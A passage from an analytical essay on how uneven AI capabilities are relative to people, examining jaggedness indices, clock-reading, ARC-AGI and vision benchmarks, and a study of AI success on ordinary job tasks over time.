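With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two *z* values. It fell because Gemini 3 Pro gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles and only 0.30 in mathematics.

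This doesn't show that Google's models are becoming smoother in general, because adding a single task could reverse the result. Suppose both models were also two standard deviations below people at reading clocks. The index for the three tasks would then rise from 1.70 to 1.76, because the other two abilities would have moved further away from clock reading, which stayed the same.

The mathematics test also leaves little room for higher scores. A perfect score gives a *z* of 2.50, which Gemini 3 Pro had nearly reached, and even a model that can solve famous open problems could not score higher.

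The cap has a similar effect. With a cap of 3, true *z* values of 10 and 3 both count as 3, so the index falls from 3.5 to 0. The cap can also hide progress, because if a model's worst ability improved from −8 to −4, it would count as −3 both times.

Morris and colleagues accept that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest setting it at a meaningful level, such as the top 1% of people (a *z* of about 2.3) or the top 0.1% (about 3.1). A ceiling makes sense for finding where people still have an advantage, since it hardly matters how far ahead a model is elsewhere, but it is a poor choice for testing whether abilities rise at the same pace because it discards much of the evidence.

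### The human yardstick

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". Suppose people average 90 at recognising faces and 20 at multiplying large numbers in their heads, with the same standard deviation for both. A machine that also scored 90 and 20 would count as smooth, while one that scored 60 at both would count as jagged. If people were measured against models instead, people would count as jagged, with excellent eyesight and poor logical deduction.

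The result also depends on which people set the standard. The puzzles in the example come from ARC-AGI-1, the first of Chollet's tests, and Morris and colleagues use a human average of 64.2%. But according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the competition built around these tests, two people who tried the private version scored 97% and 98%. If the human average were 97.5% and the standard deviation stayed the same, Gemini 3 Pro would go from half a standard deviation above the human average to one below it, and its index would rise from 0.91 to 1.64.

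Individual people are also uneven, which the human baseline doesn't show because it averages over many people. If human scores on the two tests follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.5, about 7% of people would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 400 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

All this weakens the argument that jagged AI isn't general. A jagged system is still, by definition, not uniformly general, but this now means only that its strengths and weaknesses differ from the average person's, which is true to some degree of everyone. That difference doesn't show whether its abilities share a cause, because a single change could improve every ability of a machine whose profile looks nothing like ours.

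Jaggedness still matters in practice because most jobs were designed for people, so a machine with a very different mix of abilities will often need human help. Morris and colleagues suggest that highly jagged AI will tend to complement workers, while smoother AI may replace few people until it becomes cheaper than they are, and then replace a great many at once. Closing the gaps could therefore make the effect on jobs more sudden.

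For forecasting, how uneven AI abilities are at one date matters less than whether the weak ones improve when the strong ones do, and how fast.

### Mathematics, clocks and puzzles

Mathematics is the most dramatic case of a weakness that went away. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4, released in 2023, full marks for arithmetic but none for geometry or calculus. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but according to Margondai and colleagues, experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the computers then needed days. A year later Gemini Deep Think won gold, with 35 points out of 42. It worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit of four and a half hours, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

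By November 2026, AI had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had posted a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Kelly and colleagues cite both in the introduction to their test of elementary questions.

Clock reading has improved more slowly. In 2025 Alek Safar drew 180 clock faces and asked models to tell the time, move the hands and convert time zones. The news site The Decoder reported that the best model scored 13.3% on this test, ClockBench, and people scored 89.1%. In Stanford HAI's April 2026 report, the best model scored 50.1% and people 90.1%.

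The test may have changed in between. Gemini 2.5 Pro originally scored 13.3%, but an undated leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, gives the same model 18.9%. That difference is small compared with the overall rise, so most of the improvement is probably real.

A separate clock test suggests that developers could have fixed much of this weakness sooner. In *State Beyond Appearance* (2026), the frontier model Gemini 3.1 Pro read only 22.0% of clean clock images correctly under the strictest marking, and Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, read 16.8%. After training specifically on reading dials, the small model reached 67.2%, though its average error was still 24 minutes, compared with 63 for Gemini. This fits Karpathy's view that models are bad at many things because nobody has trained them hard on those things.

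Progress on Chollet's puzzles came much faster. Margondai and colleagues report that the best systems scored under 5% on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in 2025, although people succeeded on 62% of their attempts and typically needed about two minutes. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, by the blogger ddxgz, reports that models had almost saturated ARC-AGI-2 by March 2026, when ARC-AGI-3 appeared.

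ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 unfamiliar interactive games. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% that spring. In the summer, The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2%, up from a previous record of 7.8%. Within months, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

Some of that rise may reflect how the testers ran the models. After Opus 5 took the lead, OpenAI said that its older GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Opus 5 when run through a newer programming interface with two extra settings. The Decoder quotes Chollet as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if companies report them clearly. But different settings can hardly explain a rise from under 1% to nearly 100%.

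Researchers had published tests of all three weaknesses, which gave companies a reason to work on them, so these cases are not a random sample of AI's weaknesses. They show that a well-known gap can close within a year or two, but not that lesser-known gaps are closing too. Test designers also tend to write a harder test once models master the old one, as Chollet has done twice. Whether the gaps seem to be closing therefore depends on whether a reader follows the old tests or the newest one.

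### Ten abilities in GPT-4 and GPT-5

A fixed list of abilities partly avoids this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a maximum of ten points. A total of 100 would match a well-educated adult. They scored two OpenAI models released about two years apart:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
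| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

Scores rose on seven of the ten abilities, but they became slightly more uneven, with the standard deviation growing from 2.7 to 3.1 points. Some of the weakest abilities gained the most, while others didn't change.

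The gains had different sources. GPT-4 scored zero on vision and hearing because the version Hendrycks and colleagues evaluated couldn't take in pictures or sound, and part of the later gain came from adding those inputs. Reasoning rose from 0 to 7 without any new type of input. Long-term memory stayed at zero because neither model could retain what it learned from one day to the next. For example, the researchers looked for the ability to remember a rule for formatting balance sheets that a user had explained earlier in the week.

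The table is compatible with a cause that improves many abilities but not those that depend on something the models lack, such as weights that change with experience. It does not fit a single cause that improves every ability in proportion. The scores are also coarse. Both models got 0 out of 4 for avoiding made-up answers, so a modest improvement there would not show.

GPT-5 already had the maximum score of ten in mathematics, so any later progress there, including solutions to open problems, would not raise its score. Only the scores for weaker abilities could still rise, so the profile would almost certainly look smoother. This maximum works like Morris and colleagues' cap.

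### The same pace from different starting points

METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete half the time, has no upper limit. Margondai and colleagues report that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and that in 2025 METR found broadly similar doubling rates in nine domains.

Equal doubling rates don't close a gap, but they turn it into a fixed delay:

delay = doubling time × log₂(longer horizon / shorter horizon)

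Suppose AI can do 64-minute tasks in one domain and one-minute tasks in another, and the length of tasks it can do doubles every seven months in both. The second domain is six doublings behind, so it reaches any given task length 42 months after the first. The gap in minutes keeps growing, while the ratio stays at 64 to 1 and the lag stays at 42 months. If progress sped up in both domains so that task length doubled every three months, the lag would shrink to 18 months.

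"Broadly similar" growth rates can still differ in important ways. If one horizon doubled every six months and another every eight, the ratio between them would quadruple in four years. METR's comparison also dates from 2025, before much of the recent acceleration, and covers only domains for which researchers had suitable tests.

### Vision in 2026

Evidence on vision from the second half of 2026 is mixed. The bleaker results come from *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces ActiveVision, a test with 17 kinds of task that people can't do at a glance. One task is to follow a rope through a tangle and list the labels along it, and another is to count the separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph.

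Zhang and colleagues used programs to generate each layout, so they knew the right answer, and then had an image generator redraw the layout as a realistic photograph. Three people answered 96.1% of the 85 questions correctly, taking about half a minute per question. The best model, GPT-5.5, answered nine correctly (10.6%) and scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Claude Fable 5 answered three correctly.

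The mistakes suggest that the models processed the general scene but didn't go back to check details. They left a larger share of objects uncounted when there were more objects. When they had to follow a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two.

Letting the models write their own image-processing code raised scores to between 24.7% and 50.6%, but each question then took 12 to 15 minutes. The models also did not detect when their code produced wrong results. In one maze, a program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor, and Claude accepted the resulting path even though the error was obvious from the picture.

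This is strong evidence of a weakness in the models available in July. It is little help in estimating how often that weakness matters, because Zhang and colleagues chose tasks that a model can't solve from a short description of the picture. With only nine correct answers out of 85, GPT-5.5's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 19%.

Newer models did much better when Kelly and colleagues tested them in *Humanity's First Exam*. The top five answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure, which requires all sixteen attempts at a group of variants to be right. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on that measure, at 92.4%.

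Although misread images still caused most of the wrong answers, the gap between vision and mathematics was narrowing. Two pairs of models show the change from one version to a later one. The figures are the chance of getting all sixteen answers right:

| Model | Mathematics and symbols | Vision | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 73.9% | 18.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 90.2% | 8.1 |
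| Claude Fable 5.1 | 70.8% | 30.5% | 40.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 62.4% | 20.9 |

The gap roughly halved in both cases. This is about the best recent evidence that an important weakness is shrinking, because all four models answered the same questions and were scored the same way.

The gap looks different as a ratio of failure rates. GPT-6 Astra failed about 3.5 times as often in vision as in mathematics, and GPT-6.2 Astra nearly six times as often, because it almost never failed in mathematics. The ratio barely changed between the two Claude models. I put more weight on the gap in points here, because GPT-6.2 Astra's failure rate in mathematics is equivalent to failing less than one of the 40 groups of questions.

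The newest models no longer look weak on these questions compared with people. GPT-6.2 Astra got all sixteen answers right on 90.2% of the vision groups, while individual testers answered 90.8% of all the original questions correctly on their only try. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure human consistency, but if people's errors were random, someone with 90.8% accuracy would get sixteen answers in a row right only 21% of the time. The drop from about 97% to 86% matters to anyone who needs a dependable tool, but it isn't evidence that models are less consistent than people.

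The remaining errors may be harder to fix than random mistakes. If a model answered 97% of questions correctly and its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time. The top five did much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at each question raised its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so nearly all of its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. Models from different companies also share some of these weaknesses. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

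More thinking time doesn't help much with vision, and it can make a model's abilities more jagged. With little time to reason, Gemini 4 Carbon got all sixteen answers right on 55.1% of the mathematical groups and 66.8% of the visual ones. With more time, it did so on 97.5% of the mathematical groups and 69.9% of the visual ones.

Similarly, when Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum, accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, while the cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold. So the improvement in vision between versions probably came from changes to the models, not from longer reasoning.

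### Surges and tides in ordinary work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested language models on tasks more typical of people's jobs than tracing ropes or proving theorems. They took 6,648 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what workers do, wrote examples of each, and gave them to a pool of 41 models. People with experience of the work rated how a manager would view each answer, from 1 to 9. Sixty percent of the answers scored 7 or more, which meant that a manager could use them without editing.

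The study examined whether AI automates work in "crashing waves" or as a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, models quickly go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a rising tide, they improve gradually at almost everything.

To tell the two apart, Mertens and colleagues looked at how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, tasks just beyond a model's reach will suddenly become feasible when the model improves. They found that the log-odds of success fell by only 0.27 for each tenfold increase in length. In METR's data on software and research tasks, the fall was 1.08. The table shows what those slopes would mean for a model that succeeds at 60% of one-hour tasks:

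| Length of task | Slope in ordinary work | Slope in METR's data |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 66% | 82% |
| 1 hour | 60% | 60% |
| 10 hours | 53% | 34% |
| 100 hours | 47% | 15% |

The gains from older to newer models were about the same for short and long tasks. Frontier models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Gains were also similar across kinds of job, with a few exceptions. Average success rates varied less between kinds of job than one might expect, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the written side of installation, maintenance and repair.

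MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), which announced the study in April, presents surges as the exception. The evidence that many abilities rose together in text-based work in those years is good, because it comes from thousands of ordinary tasks that were not selected to make models look weak or strong.

The tasks in Mertens and colleagues' study leave out many of the weaknesses that make AI jagged. The researchers kept only tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, and each example had to contain all the information the model needed. The study didn't measure work that requires opening files, looking at a screen, remembering last month's decisions or persuading a colleague.

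Mertens and colleagues' forecast is less certain than their description of progress so far. They expect models to succeed at 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030 if the trend continues, and they consider this a fast scenario because computing power may grow more slowly. But their data end in 2025, and METR has since found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, at least on well-specified tasks.

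A smooth average could also hide sudden advances like those Mollick describes. For example, AI might always fail at each of 100 tasks of mixed lengths until a particular month and always succeed at it afterwards, with those months spread evenly over eight years. Average success would rise by about one percentage point a month, and a task's length would not predict whether AI could do it. The data would look like a perfect rising tide, even though every worker who depended on one of those tasks would see AI master it suddenly, as in a crashing wave.

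Mertens and colleagues gave each example to only five of their 41 models, which makes it hard to track performance on a single task over time. To do that, researchers would need to give every new model the same tasks many times and see whether the success rate on each task rose gradually or jumped.
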